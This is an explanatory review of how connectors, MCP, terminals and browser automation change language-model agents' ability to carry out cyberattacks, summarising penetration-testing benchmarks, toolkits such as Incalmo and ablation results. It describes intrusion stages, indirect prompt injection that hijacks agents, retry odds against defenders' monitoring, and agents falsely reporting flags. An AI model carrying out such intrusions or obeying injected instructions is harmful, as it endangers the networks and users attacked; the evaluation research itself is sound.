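# How tools and browser control change what language models can do in cyberattacks

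## What is a connector, and how does a language model act through one?

A large language model is a program that produces text from text and, in most current systems, images. On its own it cannot open a file, visit a website or start another program. A connector is software that makes an outside program or service available to a model as tools, which are operations the model can request by name. When another program carries out those requests and returns the results, the model can work as an agent, repeatedly choosing an action and using the result to choose the next one. Companies use agents to write software, query databases and fill in web forms. Agents can also carry out steps of a cyberattack that a model on its own could only describe.

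A model without tools can still help, but a person has to do the work. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, gives an office example in which the model suggests a list of steps and the user becomes "its hands", finding the document, running the program and sending the email. Because the model cannot see what is happening, it fills the gaps by inference and can lead the user to waste hours on a wrong approach. A would-be intruder must also understand each step well enough to run it and report the outcome accurately.

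### The tool-call loop

In Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, the central point takes one sentence: "The model never runs anything on its own." The running falls to the harness, the program around the model. A task proceeds like this:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request along with a list of the available tools. Each entry gives a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs the tool accepts.
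2. The model either answers in prose or writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs. Then it stops.
3. The harness reads the call, runs the operation and captures the output.
4. The harness sends the conversation back to the model with the call and its result added at the end.
5. The model chooses again. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer, refuses to go on or reaches a limit on length.

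The harness has to send the conversation back each time because the model has no other record of the task. The harness therefore controls what the model sees next. If a program prints ten thousand lines and the harness passes on only the first few hundred, the model doesn't see the rest. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted such cuts in a test of agents run by government institutes and offices from Singapore, the United Kingdom and seven other participants. On a set of hacking exercises, the harness truncated about 3% of the output from typed commands for both models tested, called Model E and Model F in the report. For Python scripts, it truncated 7.4% of the output for Model E and 1.7% for Model F, probably because Model E's scripts produced longer output.

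The model also receives an error message when a tool call fails. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 as an open standard for linking models to tools and data, has rules for handling these errors. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a travel tool that rejects a departure date in the past. The tool returns an explanation and the current date, and the harness should show both to the model so it can correct the input and retry. Much of hacking is trial and error, so an agent that can read its own error messages has a clear advantage over a list of instructions, though this depends on the model using those messages. Seah and colleagues found that Model E made the same call with the same inputs at least three turns in a row in 28.9% of its runs, and Model F did so in 12.4%.

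Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers. Most tool calls go to code that the customer writes and runs, and the model receives the tool's description and results but not its code. For some common operations, such as typing commands and controlling a desktop or browser, Anthropic publishes a standard tool description and leaves the execution to the customer. It has trained its models on thousands of successful runs with those exact descriptions. The company says the models call these tools more reliably than custom equivalents and recover better from errors.

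### An example: why is this website slow?

In September 2025 Google released a connector that lets an AI agent operate Chrome and use its DevTools, the browser's built-in tools for inspecting web pages. Google's *Chrome DevTools (MCP) for your AI agent* (2025) compares coding agents without one to programmers wearing a blindfold, because they cannot see what their code does in a browser. An administrator could use the connector to investigate why their own website loads slowly.

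Zeunert (2025), in *Performance Debugging With The Chrome DevTools MCP Server*, tested the connector with Google's Gemini model for DebugBear, a website monitoring company. One test used a very simple page on Zeunert's own computer, with a simulated slow mobile connection. The agent called a tool to record a performance trace, a log of everything the browser does while a page loads. The harness passed the call to the connector, Chrome loaded the page, and the result showed that the main content took 1,383 milliseconds to appear. Zeunert then asked the model what it would change and allowed it to edit the file. The model proposed deferring a script that was delaying the display. The harness required approval before making any changes, and Zeunert approved the edit. On a second measurement, the main content appeared after 628 milliseconds, and the warning about the script was gone.

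In that short exchange, the model took measurements, diagnosed the problem, made a change and checked that the change worked. Zeunert supplied two or three sentences and a few approvals.

The connector also summarized the data before passing it to the model. When Zeunert recorded the home page of the publishing platform Substack, the full trace was 29.8 megabytes, but the connector gave the model a 48-line text summary of less than 4 kilobytes. Google's engineers had learned to summarize traces by trial and error. According to AI Engineer's (2026) account of their talk, they first assumed that an agent needed only enough browser data, and gave it raw traces of roughly 50,000 lines. These overwhelmed the models' context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

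The summary showed that Substack's main content appeared after 1,082 milliseconds, 837 of which passed before the browser began to load it. Zeunert asked how to fix the delay and got a long generic answer. After he reminded the model that he was asking about this particular site, it called a second tool, which ran three checks on how the page loads its main image. The page failed all three, and the model's advice became specific. Zeunert noted that the analysis closely matched what DevTools displays to a human user. So a good part of the expertise came from Google's diagnostic software, while the model picked the right tool, read the summary and acted on it. Judging how much a model contributed to an agent's success, in web design or in hacking, requires separating the model's work from that of its tools.

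### Terminals, browsers and specialised programs

Three kinds of access matter most for cyberattacks. The first is a terminal, a window where typed commands can do nearly everything an operating system allows, such as reading files, running programs and contacting other machines. It suits language models well because both the commands and the output are text. In the exercise Seah and colleagues describe, the agents mainly used a terminal and a tool for running Python scripts.

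A browser is harder for a model to use, because web pages are made for people to look at. Browser automation, the control of a browser by a program, can present a page to a model as structure or as a picture. The structural view usually comes from the accessibility tree, which browsers build for aids such as screen readers. Cloudflare (2026) describes the tree as giving each element's role, name, state, value and place in the page's hierarchy. A login form becomes a few lines that list two text fields and a button, and the model can refer to the button directly without reading the page's source code, most of which concerns appearance.

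The other way is to send a screenshot and let the model answer with coordinates for a click. The guidance for Playwright, a browser-automation library, favours sending the page's structure as text because it is cheaper, faster and more precise. Text takes fewer tokens (the units in which models process input) than images do, and a reference identifies an element exactly, while a coordinate is a guess that fails when the layout shifts. The guidance recommends adding screenshots for charts, image-heavy layouts and applications that draw their own graphics, where the structure leaves out important content. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* uses both structure and screenshots, and gives the model 27 operations by default, such as opening a page, reading it and clicking.

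Computer use extends the screenshot method to the whole screen. The model reads images of a desktop and issues mouse and keyboard actions, so it can operate programs that have no connector or web page, although working from pixels is imprecise.

A connector can also give a model access to specialised programs, such as Chrome's performance tools or a company database. In security work, these include scanners, which list the services a machine offers to the network or compare its software with catalogues of known flaws. Defenders run such programs every day, and attackers use many of them too. The connector gives the model a short list of operations with fixed inputs and, if it is well designed, output of a manageable size. A model with a terminal can often start the same program directly, so the categories overlap.

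### The Model Context Protocol

MCP divides the work among three pieces of software, which Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* calls the host, client and server. The host is the application a person uses, such as a chat program or a code editor. A server is a program that offers tools, and despite the name it may run on the same computer as the host. The host creates a separate client to manage its connection to each server. In Zeunert's test, Gemini's command-line program was the host and Google's connector was the server, which controlled Chrome.

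A host can use a server without advance information about its tools. The host's client requests a list, and the server returns each tool's name, description and input schema. The host merges the lists from all its servers into one registry for the model. A server can also notify the client when its list changes, and the client then fetches the new one. An agent can therefore gain a new tool while it is running, without anyone rewriting the application.

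A connector standard such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP) mostly saves labour. Without a standard, each application needs its own integration for each service, so five applications and twenty services could require a hundred pieces of custom code. With one, each application implements the client side once and each service implements the server side once, for a total of twenty-five. The introduction on the MCP site compares the standard to a USB-C port, and GitHub described a growing need to connect models to outside systems "securely, consistently, and across platforms". MCP gives a model no ability that custom code could not, and the loop works without it. But ready-made connectors save users the work of writing their own, including attackers such as the operators of a 2025 espionage campaign that used MCP.

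The current version is named after its release date, 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that the main change is that each request now contains all the information a server needs to handle it, whereas earlier versions relied on a continuing session. Some tasks still need continuity, such as those that use an open browser window. For these, the server can issue a handle, a short identifier that the model receives in one result and includes in later calls. In November 2026, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol moved to two releases a year and set 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next one.

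Anthropic donated the Model Context Protocol in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up. Under the protocol's governance rules, individuals hold the maintainer posts and no company has a reserved seat. Two lead maintainers can veto any decision, and one of them, David Soria Parra, co-invented the protocol.

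At the time of the donation, Model Context Protocol (2025) reported 10,000 active servers and more than 97 million monthly downloads of its software development kits, the code libraries programmers use to build clients and servers. By July 2026, the main kits alone had close to half a billion downloads a month. Automated build systems download these libraries repeatedly, so there are far fewer people than downloads. The number of connectors may be a more informative measure. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* reports over 950 servers in Claude's own directory.

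### The stages of an intrusion, and how evaluators score them

An intrusion usually begins with reconnaissance, in which the attacker finds out what systems a target runs and where they may be weak. The attacker then exploits a weakness to gain access or run code without permission. This first access is often to an ordinary account on an unimportant machine, so the attacker tries to gain higher privileges there and then to reach other machines in the same network, which is called lateral movement. Many attackers also leave themselves a way back in. Finally, the attacker carries out the purpose of the intrusion, such as copying data out, encrypting it for ransom or shutting down a service. In real intrusions, attackers skip stages and return to earlier ones, because what they find on one machine determines what is worth trying on the next. An agent that can see each result and adjust is therefore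 better suited to an intrusion than a plan written beforehand.

Researchers test these skills in artificial settings such as capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges. A capture-the-flag challenge is a security exercise in which a player must solve a problem, such as breaking a weak cipher or getting into a deliberately flawed website, to recover a hidden piece of data called the flag. Scoring is simple because the player either recovers the flag or does not. Seah and colleagues used two collections of these challenges, Intercode and the harder Cybench. A cyber range is a simulated network built for attack and defence exercises. Researchers can use one to test whether an agent links many steps across several machines, which a single challenge seldom requires.

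Agents do not behave identically from one run to the next, so the number of attempts matters. The measure pass@k is the probability that a model solves a task at least once in k attempts, usually averaged over a set of tasks. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A task that the model solves one time in ten has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@10 of about 65%. The average pass@1 across many tasks isn't enough to predict the average pass@10. A model that always solves one task in ten and never solves the others also has an average pass@1 of 10%, but its average pass@10 is still 10%.

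In the joint exercise, Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, and Model E did so for 39. Seah and colleagues suggested that future exercises consider pass@k, since it fits cases where a single success is enough. This applies to an attacker who can retry easily and unnoticed. The success rate on the first try is a better guide for networks where failed attempts lock accounts or alert the defenders.

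### Agents as attackers and agents as victims

*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) divides research on agent security into threats to agents and the use of agents in cyber offence and defence. The best-known threat to agents is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker targets the agent's user by hiding an instruction in a web page or file. The agent reads the instruction during an innocent task, and the model follows it as though the user had written it. This can happen because the user's request and the results of tool calls reach the model in the same conversation.

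When a person uses a model to attack others, the agent is doing what its user asked and has not been hijacked. How much tools and browser control help that person depends on the model's skill and how readily it complies with harmful requests, not on how well it resists hidden instructions.

Tests for malicious requests and tests for hidden instructions have different pass criteria. In the strand of the joint exercise that dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Seah and colleagues passed an agent on a malicious request only if it refused outright. When a harmless request came with material that contained a hidden instruction, an agent that refused the whole task failed, because it should have ignored only the hidden instruction. Both dangers can occur in one incident. An outsider who hijacks an agent with a terminal inside a company gains a foothold there and can use the agent's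 tools for later stages of the attack.

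## How much of a model's hacking ability comes from its tools?

An agent's success at breaking into a test network depends partly on the model and partly on the software around it. To separate these effects, researchers give different models the same tools or run an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure its contribution. Most of this work concerns penetration testing, in which an organisation authorises an attack on its own systems to find their weaknesses. The results vary widely. One toolkit raised the number of simulated networks a model could break into from 3 to 37 out of 40, while in other experiments removing tools barely changed the scores. Much of the variation comes from what the researchers counted as a tool, how many steps the attack required and how good the model was to begin with.

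### What tools add

Tools let a model act and read the results, and the amount of detail they return matters. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 open-source penetration-testing systems and two general coding agents on one set of web challenges, all using the same DeepSeek model. Two of them ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One gave the model a plain terminal, and the other, Tinyctfer, made it write and run a Python script for every test. When a practice website rejected an input, the terminal returned the site's full reply, including which character was not allowed, so the model could adjust. Tinyctfer kept only a note that the site had blocked the attempt.

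Some attacks require faster reactions than this loop allows. Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025), in *From Capabilities to Performance*, tested three models and three agent systems on tasks that required intercepting network traffic. All of them scored zero. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to the need to react in under a second and partly to the models seeing only a text description of a changing network. The models were from the GPT-4 generation, but an agent still has to wait for its model to write each tool call.

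Tools can also hold information that the model would otherwise lose. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes a run of 108 commands that left the model with 54,000 tokens of accumulated text. One command returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths. A password discovered early in such a run may matter only much later, on a different machine, when it is hard to find among the other text. A harness can store the password separately and supply it when the model needs it.

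Notes help only if the model reads them. Tinyctfer gave its model a notebook, and the model wrote in it often, but Peng and colleagues found only two occasions in all the logs when it read its notes. One was at the end of a task, and the other led the model back to a fruitless approach. Another system, CHYing, kept only the ten most recent messages and repeatedly retried its earlier attempts. SickHackShark avoided the problem by showing the model the important findings again on every turn. On a challenge that required combining several flaws, it used an early discovery to complete the later stages.

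A harness can also run several agents at once. CTFSOLVER, the highest scorer in the comparison, used one agent to explore a website and draft suggestions, then had others try different suggestions at the same time. When one succeeded, the rest could stop. The agents needed little communication with each other, which avoided the misunderstandings that hurt some of the more elaborate teams. In H-Pentest, for example, three planners sent advice to the same agent, and the advice sometimes conflicted.

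Finally, a ready-made program can substitute for skill. A scanner contains years of other people's knowledge about how to recognise a service from its replies, so the model only has to choose the scanner and read the report. This can help a lot with tasks that language models do badly. *ACTS A multi-tier benchmark evaluating LLM cipher identification under controlled blind conditions* (Ibrahim and Salama, 2026) tested whether language models could identify which of seven kinds of encryption had produced a file. They were right 71.7% of the time when file names and other context gave clues, and 30.8% of the time without them. A conventional statistical program trained on measurements of the files reached 69.2%. Giving an agent general analysis tools recovered only part of the lost accuracy, so access to a relevant program does not always make up for missing skill.

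### The value of another try

Feedback is very valuable in a long attack because the risk of failure compounds with each step. If an intrusion takes ten steps in a row and the agent has one try at each, with an 80% chance of success, it completes all ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

If the agent can see when a step fails and try again, up to three tries in all, it gets stuck on a step only when all three tries fail, which has a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8%. It then completes all ten steps about 92% of the time (0.992¹⁰), even though the model still has the same 80% chance of success on each try.

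Retrying costs more when someone is watching. Suppose each attempt, successful or not, carries a 5% chance that a defender notices and ends the run. An attempt then succeeds unnoticed with a probability of 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 and fails unnoticed with a probability of 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19. The chance of getting through one step within three tries is

0.76 × (1 + 0.19 + 0.19²) ≈ 0.932

and the chance of getting through ten is about 49%. Unlimited tries would raise this only to 53%, because detection now causes nearly all the failures. Even so, the agent does far better than it would with one try per step, which under the same monitoring would succeed about 6% of the time.

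These figures assume that tries are independent, so a failure doesn't change the odds of the next try. Real agents often fail for a reason that persists. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that extracted scrambled passwords from a practice machine and failed 47 times to crack them. It never considered a flaw in the login page that made cracking unnecessary. If every failure in the example were of this kind, three tries per step would be no better than one, and the chance of success would stay at 11%. The real benefit of retrying lies somewhere between these two cases. A fresh attempt can succeed where an earlier one failed, as shown by the mixed results on about half of the Intercode tasks in the government institutes' joint exercise.

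The figures also apply only if the agent can recognise failure. Eight of the 13 specialised systems that Peng and colleagues tested reported a false flag on at least one challenge, often because the model mistook other encoded text for the answer. An agent that mistakes a wrong answer for the right one does not try again. A failed attempt can also change the target. Happe and Cito (2026) note in *Cochise* that an exploit may crash the machine and that repeated password guesses may lock the account.

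Longer runs bring similar gains on some targets but not on others. The UK AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance on two simulated networks kept rising with the computing budget. In the joint exercise, Seah and colleagues found that extra tokens had largely stopped helping before a run reached one million. Model E used its whole budget on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but it was pursuing approaches that didn't work, and doubling the budget made almost no difference.

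### Incalmo: the strongest case for tools

The largest measured effect of a toolkit comes from Incalmo, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built for attacks that cross many machines. To test it, Singer and colleagues made MHBench, a set of 40 simulated networks with 22 to 50 machines each. They modelled some on real incidents, including the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, in which the attackers went through web servers to reach 48 databases. An agent succeeded on a network if it reached at least one critical asset, such as an important machine or a sensitive file, in at least one of five trials of up to 75 minutes each.

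Singer and colleagues used logs to find out why existing systems did badly. They looked most closely at the best one, a terminal with instructions they had written with a security expert. Depending on the model and the network, 47% to 90% of the tasks it attempted were irrelevant to the goal, and it got the commands wrong in another 6% to 41%. Early mistakes also hid later targets, because an agent that fails to enter one machine never sees the machines behind it.

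With Incalmo, the model doesn't have to write the individual commands. It plans the attack using five tasks: scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, search a machine for useful information, and copy data out. Specialised programs work out the details of each task and carry it out. Singer and colleagues call these programs agents, although in the standard version they contain no language model. Incalmo also keeps a database of what the attack has uncovered, works out possible routes through the network, and manages the machines already under its control. The model can look up the stored findings and routes when needed, so it does not have to keep every past result in its context.

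With Claude Sonnet 4 as the model for both, Incalmo reached a critical asset in 37 of the 40 networks, and the terminal system reached one in 3. Incalmo succeeded in all five trials on 28 networks. However, it collected every critical asset in only 9 networks and at least half of the critical assets in 21. The terminal system never collected more than 24% of them in any network. Successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost no more than $15 in model fees.

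The choice of model mattered much less than the toolkit. Singer and colleagues tested Incalmo with ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on ten of the networks, and each model succeeded on six to nine networks. Small models with Incalmo succeeded on nine of the ten, while larger models with a terminal succeeded on two. In the Equifax simulation, Sonnet 4 with a terminal copied out one file. Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller and older model, copied data from 25 databases with Incalmo.

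In a further ablation, Singer and colleagues replaced the five high-level tasks with 19 small operations, and none of the ten models succeeded on any of the ten networks. The small operations included working exploits, so the models had the techniques but could not combine them. However, the models also could not use a terminal freely in this version, so the limited set of operations may explain some of the failure. Removing access to the stored findings and routes had a smaller effect, with each model succeeding on one to five fewer networks.

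In another test, Singer and colleagues replaced Incalmo's conventional programs with agents running on Claude Sonnet 3.5. Incalmo failed on all three networks they tried when they replaced all five programs at once, but succeeded on all three when they replaced only the program for moving between machines. Much of Incalmo's skill therefore came from code that people had written, while the model decided what to do next.

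In many trials, the model could have queried Incalmo for more routes but did not, and sometimes it stopped after finding one critical asset. The three networks where Incalmo failed all required the model to scan once from outside the network and again from inside. The models apparently did not account for the same scan giving different results from different places.

Results from the 37 networks are weaker evidence about real targets, because no one was defending the simulated networks and every weakness in them was already public. The same team also designed the toolkit and the test, and wrote the instructions for the terminal system. In its June 2025 summary of an earlier round on ten networks, Anthropic acknowledged that the researchers had built some of the tooling with these scenarios in mind. An attacker would need to add new tools to threaten a real network.

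### The same test without the toolkit

In early 2026, Anthropic repeated the Equifax simulation with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, giving it only a terminal on a Linux machine with widely available security programs. It completed the attack in two of five trials. Under the same conditions, the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 had given up before it found any of the target machines, though with Incalmo it had taken files from all 48 databases.

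On this network, the newer model could do much of what the toolkit had done for the older one. It recognised the weakness in the web server and wrote working code from memory to exploit it, both of which Incalmo had previously handled. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 3.5 had already been able to plan such an attack, but lacked the technical knowledge and gave up too easily when something went wrong.

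In *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2026), a well-known writer on computer security, quoted Anthropic's announcement and remarked that models were improving at this "faster than I expected". The main qualification, also in the announcement, is that Sonnet 4.5 could do without the toolkit on only a minority of the nine networks Anthropic tested. With standard tools, it made no meaningful progress on five of them.

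Two successes in five trials is also a very rough measurement, compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The toolkit may also have helped the older model copy more data. Anthropic's announcement says that Sonnet 4.5 could copy out all the simulated personal data, but its side-by-side comparison lists at least two database files for Sonnet 4.5 and 48 for the older model with Incalmo.

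The Equifax network was probably a favourable case. Its weakness has been public since 2017 and is well documented, so a model could have learned about it in training. Anthropic lists this among its caveats, along with the absence of active defences. Later models might succeed on the five networks where Sonnet 4.5 made no progress.

### Taking tools away

In the joint exercise, Seah and colleagues removed either the terminal tool or the tool for running Python scripts. Scores fell only slightly, less than we would expect from Incalmo. The researchers' statistical analysis, which accounted for differences between tasks and models, found no significant effect on scores. However, on the Intercode challenges, removing the Python tool raised token use 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F.

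The models worked around the missing tool by using the remaining one to start the other program, since both programs were still installed on the machine. They had to discover this themselves, because their instructions still listed the missing tool, and they sometimes tried to call it. The experiment therefore measured the effect of losing a convenient route to a program, and it provides little evidence about the effect of losing the program itself. Seah and colleagues recommend that future tests remove the software completely.

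Similarly, when Peng and colleagues cut down the large collection of security tools in one of their systems, CyberStrikeAI, its score stayed about the same. The model wrote its own Python code to replace the missing tools, although this worked poorly on hard challenges. Removing tools also had little effect on defenders' work. In *LEGION* (2026), a benchmark in which agents investigate simulated attacks, the researchers withheld the tools that did some of the detection themselves, such as one that listed risky users. The agents found slightly less of the evidence, and the other results barely changed.

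In Peng and colleagues' comparison, general coding agents with a plain terminal outperformed most specialised systems. The two general agents had standard security programs and short instructions, and they scored 72 and 69 points. Nine of the 13 specialised systems scored lower than both, including one that scored 18. The best specialised system, CTFSOLVER, scored 88, so custom design could still help. Rules about which tool to use often hindered the model, as they did in Tinyctfer.

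Extra knowledge did not reliably help either. Several of the systems searched a library of security information during an attack and added what they found to the model's context. Peng and colleagues switched the library off in six of them, and four did better without it, including Cruiser, which rose from 42 points to 57. The library often returned material about the wrong kind of weakness, which misled the model. A library of tested examples did help with exploiting specific known flaws. In more than half of the runs on one such challenge, the model had identified the flaw correctly but could not write a working exploit.

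Agent skills package this kind of knowledge as written instructions that a model can load for particular tasks. *When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam et al., 2026) reanalysed an experiment that in effect tested them. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted each of 15 capture-the-flag challenges three times under each of four conditions, for 180 runs in total. It had the same tools in every run, connected through MCP. Only the amount of written guidance changed, from 591 tokens describing the tools to 36,001 tokens of attack templates, lessons from earlier runs and other notes.

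The agent succeeded in 35 of 45 attempts (77.8%) with the least guidance and 39 of 45 (86.7%) with the most. The spread was 8.9 percentage points, and the p-value was 0.71, meaning that if guidance made no difference, chance would produce variation at least this large about 71% of the time.

Chacko and colleagues' explanation, which they call the feedback-bandwidth hypothesis, is that instructions help most when a model cannot easily tell whether it is on the right track. In these challenges, the tools returned precise, structured results within seconds, so the model could correct itself without instructions. On SkillsBench, a benchmark covering 11 fields, skills produced an average gain of 16.2 points. The gain was 51.9 points in healthcare but only 4.5 in software engineering, where feedback is plentiful.

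The experiment cannot establish this idea. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from a loss of 6.8 points to an improvement of 24.6, a range that includes the SkillsBench average. The agent also succeeded in more than three-quarters of its attempts with hardly any guidance, which left little room for improvement. Chacko and colleagues acknowledge both problems. A proper test would use harder challenges and vary both the guidance and the quality of the feedback.

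In one case, more guidance may have done harm. On a challenge that involved measuring small differences in response time, the agent failed all three attempts with minimal guidance, succeeded twice with the attack templates and succeeded once with all the guidance. The additional lessons had led it to use a technique that did not suit the problem. Three attempts per condition are too few to show much, but Peng and colleagues' results with knowledge libraries follow the same pattern.

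### Do custom tools matter less as models improve?

Happe and Cito ask whether models will always need specialized hacking harnesses or only need them while the models are weak. Their program, Cochise, is deliberately small, with 630 lines of code. The core code of three other systems is 3 to 15 times as long. One part of Cochise keeps the overall plan, and another carries out one task at a time through a terminal and reports back. They tested it on the Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a practice network of five Windows servers in three domains (groups of accounts and machines managed together). Cochise began with access to a machine inside the network.

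Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 each took over all three domains in three of five runs. Happe and Cito attribute the hacking ability to the models because the harness contains so little. They add that GOAD resembles a badly maintained network at a small or medium-sized company, and that it is now too easy a test to measure much further progress.

Deng and colleagues tested this more directly by running five existing systems with older and newer models. The systems solved 27% to 39% of 104 web challenges with GPT-4o and 40% to 49% with GPT-5. They conclude that the gap between the best and worst systems shrank by half, from 44% to 22.5% of the lowest score, though in percentage points it shrank only from 12 to 9. Every system solved more challenges with the newer model, but the designers' choices still made some difference.

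Their explanation is that designers had mostly been making up for temporary weaknesses in the models. One system summarised its own history because early models could take in little text. Others split a job among several agents because one model could not follow long instructions, or looked up instructions for security programs that the model did not know how to use. Newer models need less of this help.

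Then Deng and colleagues built a system of their own, PentestGPT v2, and the gap opened up again. With GPT-5.2 in its extended reasoning mode, the four older systems they retested solved between 50% and 61% of the web challenges, and the new one solved 85%. They also added its parts one at a time to a model with a simple terminal:

| Parts in use | Web challenges solved | Practice machines fully taken over (of 13) | GOAD servers compromised (of 5) |
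|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal only | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| Plus the tool layer | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| Plus planning | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| Plus memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The tool layer gave the model 38 security programs with clearly defined inputs, along with packaged attack techniques and reference material. It raised scores by 14 points on the web challenges, which usually take one to three steps, but did not raise them on the GOAD network, where an attack takes five to ten. The planning component estimated how difficult each line of attack was and dropped the unpromising ones. The new agent took an average of 5.1 steps down a path before changing course, compared with 12.4 for an older agent. The memory component stored passwords and other findings, and with it the agent reached a fourth server. Because the components were added one after another, some of the later gains may depend on the earlier components.

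Deng and colleagues read the records of 200 failed runs and judged that better tools or knowledge could have prevented 42% of the failures. In the other 58%, the agent had what it needed but forgot a finding, committed too early to one approach, never stopped exploring or could not connect the steps. This second kind made up 79% of the failures on GOAD.

This can be reconciled with Incalmo, where success on networks with many machines depended on the toolkit, because Incalmo supplied more than security programs. It also let the model plan in large steps and kept track of what the attack had found. Both sets of results suggest that individual tools help most with short tasks, while software that organises the work helps more on long attacks. Models need fewer ready-made techniques as they learn more about security, but there is much less evidence that they need less help with planning and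 memory.

Cochise is small, but it has a separate planner. Happe and Cito also tried an even simpler coding agent, which had no way of managing a long task. It completed only the first stage of an attack on GOAD. They caution that this was a pilot with one combination of model and harness.

The Cochise results also show how hard it is to compare studies. Deng and colleagues had tested an earlier version of Cochise with Gemini 3 Flash on the same practice network, and it compromised two of the five servers. Happe and Cito ran a newer version with a preview of the same model, and it took over all three domains in most runs. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the changes to Cochise, the length of the runs or some other detail of the setup.

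*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) reviews published benchmarks and concludes that the gap between a model alone and the same model in an agent harness is larger than the gap between one generation of models and the next. This is compatible with the success of plain coding agents, because giving a model with no tools a terminal makes a huge difference, and going from a terminal to a custom toolkit usually makes a smaller one.

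*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) argues that method can matter more than tools. It compares general models given web-testing tools with a specialised system that follows a professional testing procedure and uses no outside security programs. But the specialised system also runs on a model adapted to security work, so the comparison cannot show how much of its advantage came from the procedure. Comparisons over time have the same weakness when newer agents have both a better model and a better harness. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026), which tracks the progress of penetration-testing agents, therefore describes the trend without drawing a conclusion about its cause.

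Custom harnesses may remain most useful for small models. Happe and Cito note that concerns about privacy and dependence on foreign suppliers are pushing organisations towards cheaper models they can run themselves. Attackers have reasons to prefer such models too, since no provider monitors their use. But the small models that did well with Incalmo all came from commercial providers. Singer and colleagues got meaningful results only with closed models, and when they tried DeepSeek and Llama 3 with the older attack systems, those models could not run commands correctly. Cheap commercial models have since improved a lot. In Happe and Cito's test, Gemini 3 Flash took over the whole network as often as Opus 4.7 did, and cost $1.75 an hour to run compared with $21.35.

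## What does control of a web browser add?

A model with a terminal can visit a website without a browser by sending the server a request and reading the text that comes back. On a simple site, that text is the whole page. Many newer applications first send a nearly empty page and a JavaScript program, and the menus, forms and records appear only after a browser runs the program. A model with a browser can see the finished page, while one without a browser has to read the code and work out which further requests the program would have made.

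### Scripts, logins and forms

Logins raise a similar problem. When a user signs in, the server issues a token, and the browser attaches it to every later request. The browser also returns the hidden values that many forms contain and keeps its place in a sequence such as a checkout, where each page opens only after the earlier ones are complete. A script can do all of this too, but the agent has to notice each requirement and write code to meet it, whereas in a browser it just fills in the fields and clicks. Screenshots can also show the agent a page's visual content.

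These differences matter most in reconnaissance. Surveying a web application largely means finding its pages and the inputs each one accepts, and an agent can't test a form it never reached. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of penetration-testing tools for language models, compares two ways of surveying the parts of a site that require a login. The Client Spider, a crawler for the ZAP security scanner, replays a recorded login and needs a new recording for each target. Browser automation can log in during the scan. Neither gets past a login that demands a second factor, such as a code sent to a phone.

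Some flaws also take effect only in a browser. Cross-site scripting, for example, lets an attacker plant a script in a page so that it runs in another visitor's browser. A plain request can show that the page contains the script, but confirming that the script runs requires loading the page in a browser. According to *Autonomous Intelligent Agents for Natural-Language-Driven Web Execution with Integrated Security Assurance* (2026), security scanners typically work at the level of requests and miss such flaws. The paper's own system uses a language model to turn plain-English instructions into browser scripts. The model's first drafts were only 55–65% reliable, and five further techniques raised this to 90–95%.

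Browsers also slow agents down. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) observe in *Baselines Before Architecture* that much web hacking is a programming task. A coding agent can write a script that tries many inputs in a loop, read the output and revise the script, so a single tool call covers many attempts. An agent that clicks through pages usually needs a tool call for each step and then waits for the page to load. *Agentic Security* recommends using the browser to log in and then passing the logged-in session to other tools.

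### An early test with GPT-4

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early experiment, tested an agent on sandboxed websites with 15 vulnerabilities, from those open to simple database attacks to those that required combining two techniques. The agent had a terminal, a Python interpreter and a headless browser (one that runs without displaying a window). The harness gave the model the text and structure of each page but no images. The agent also had six public documents about web hacking and detailed instructions that encouraged it to try different strategies, but it was not told which vulnerability each site contained.

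GPT-4 exploited 11 of the 15 flaws (73.3%) at least once in five tries of up to ten minutes each. It succeeded in 42.7% of its tries overall, and in all five tries on two of the flaws. GPT-3.5 succeeded on one flaw (6.7%) and the eight open models on none. Many of the open models could not call the tools correctly. OpenChat 3.5 could, and it tried the right kind of attack about a quarter of the time, but it did not adjust to the website's responses.

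The loop mattered in the successful attacks because the model had to use each result to decide what to try next. One kind of database attack took GPT-4 an average of 44.3 tool calls, including those that led nowhere. The model had to learn how the database was organised before it could extract anything.

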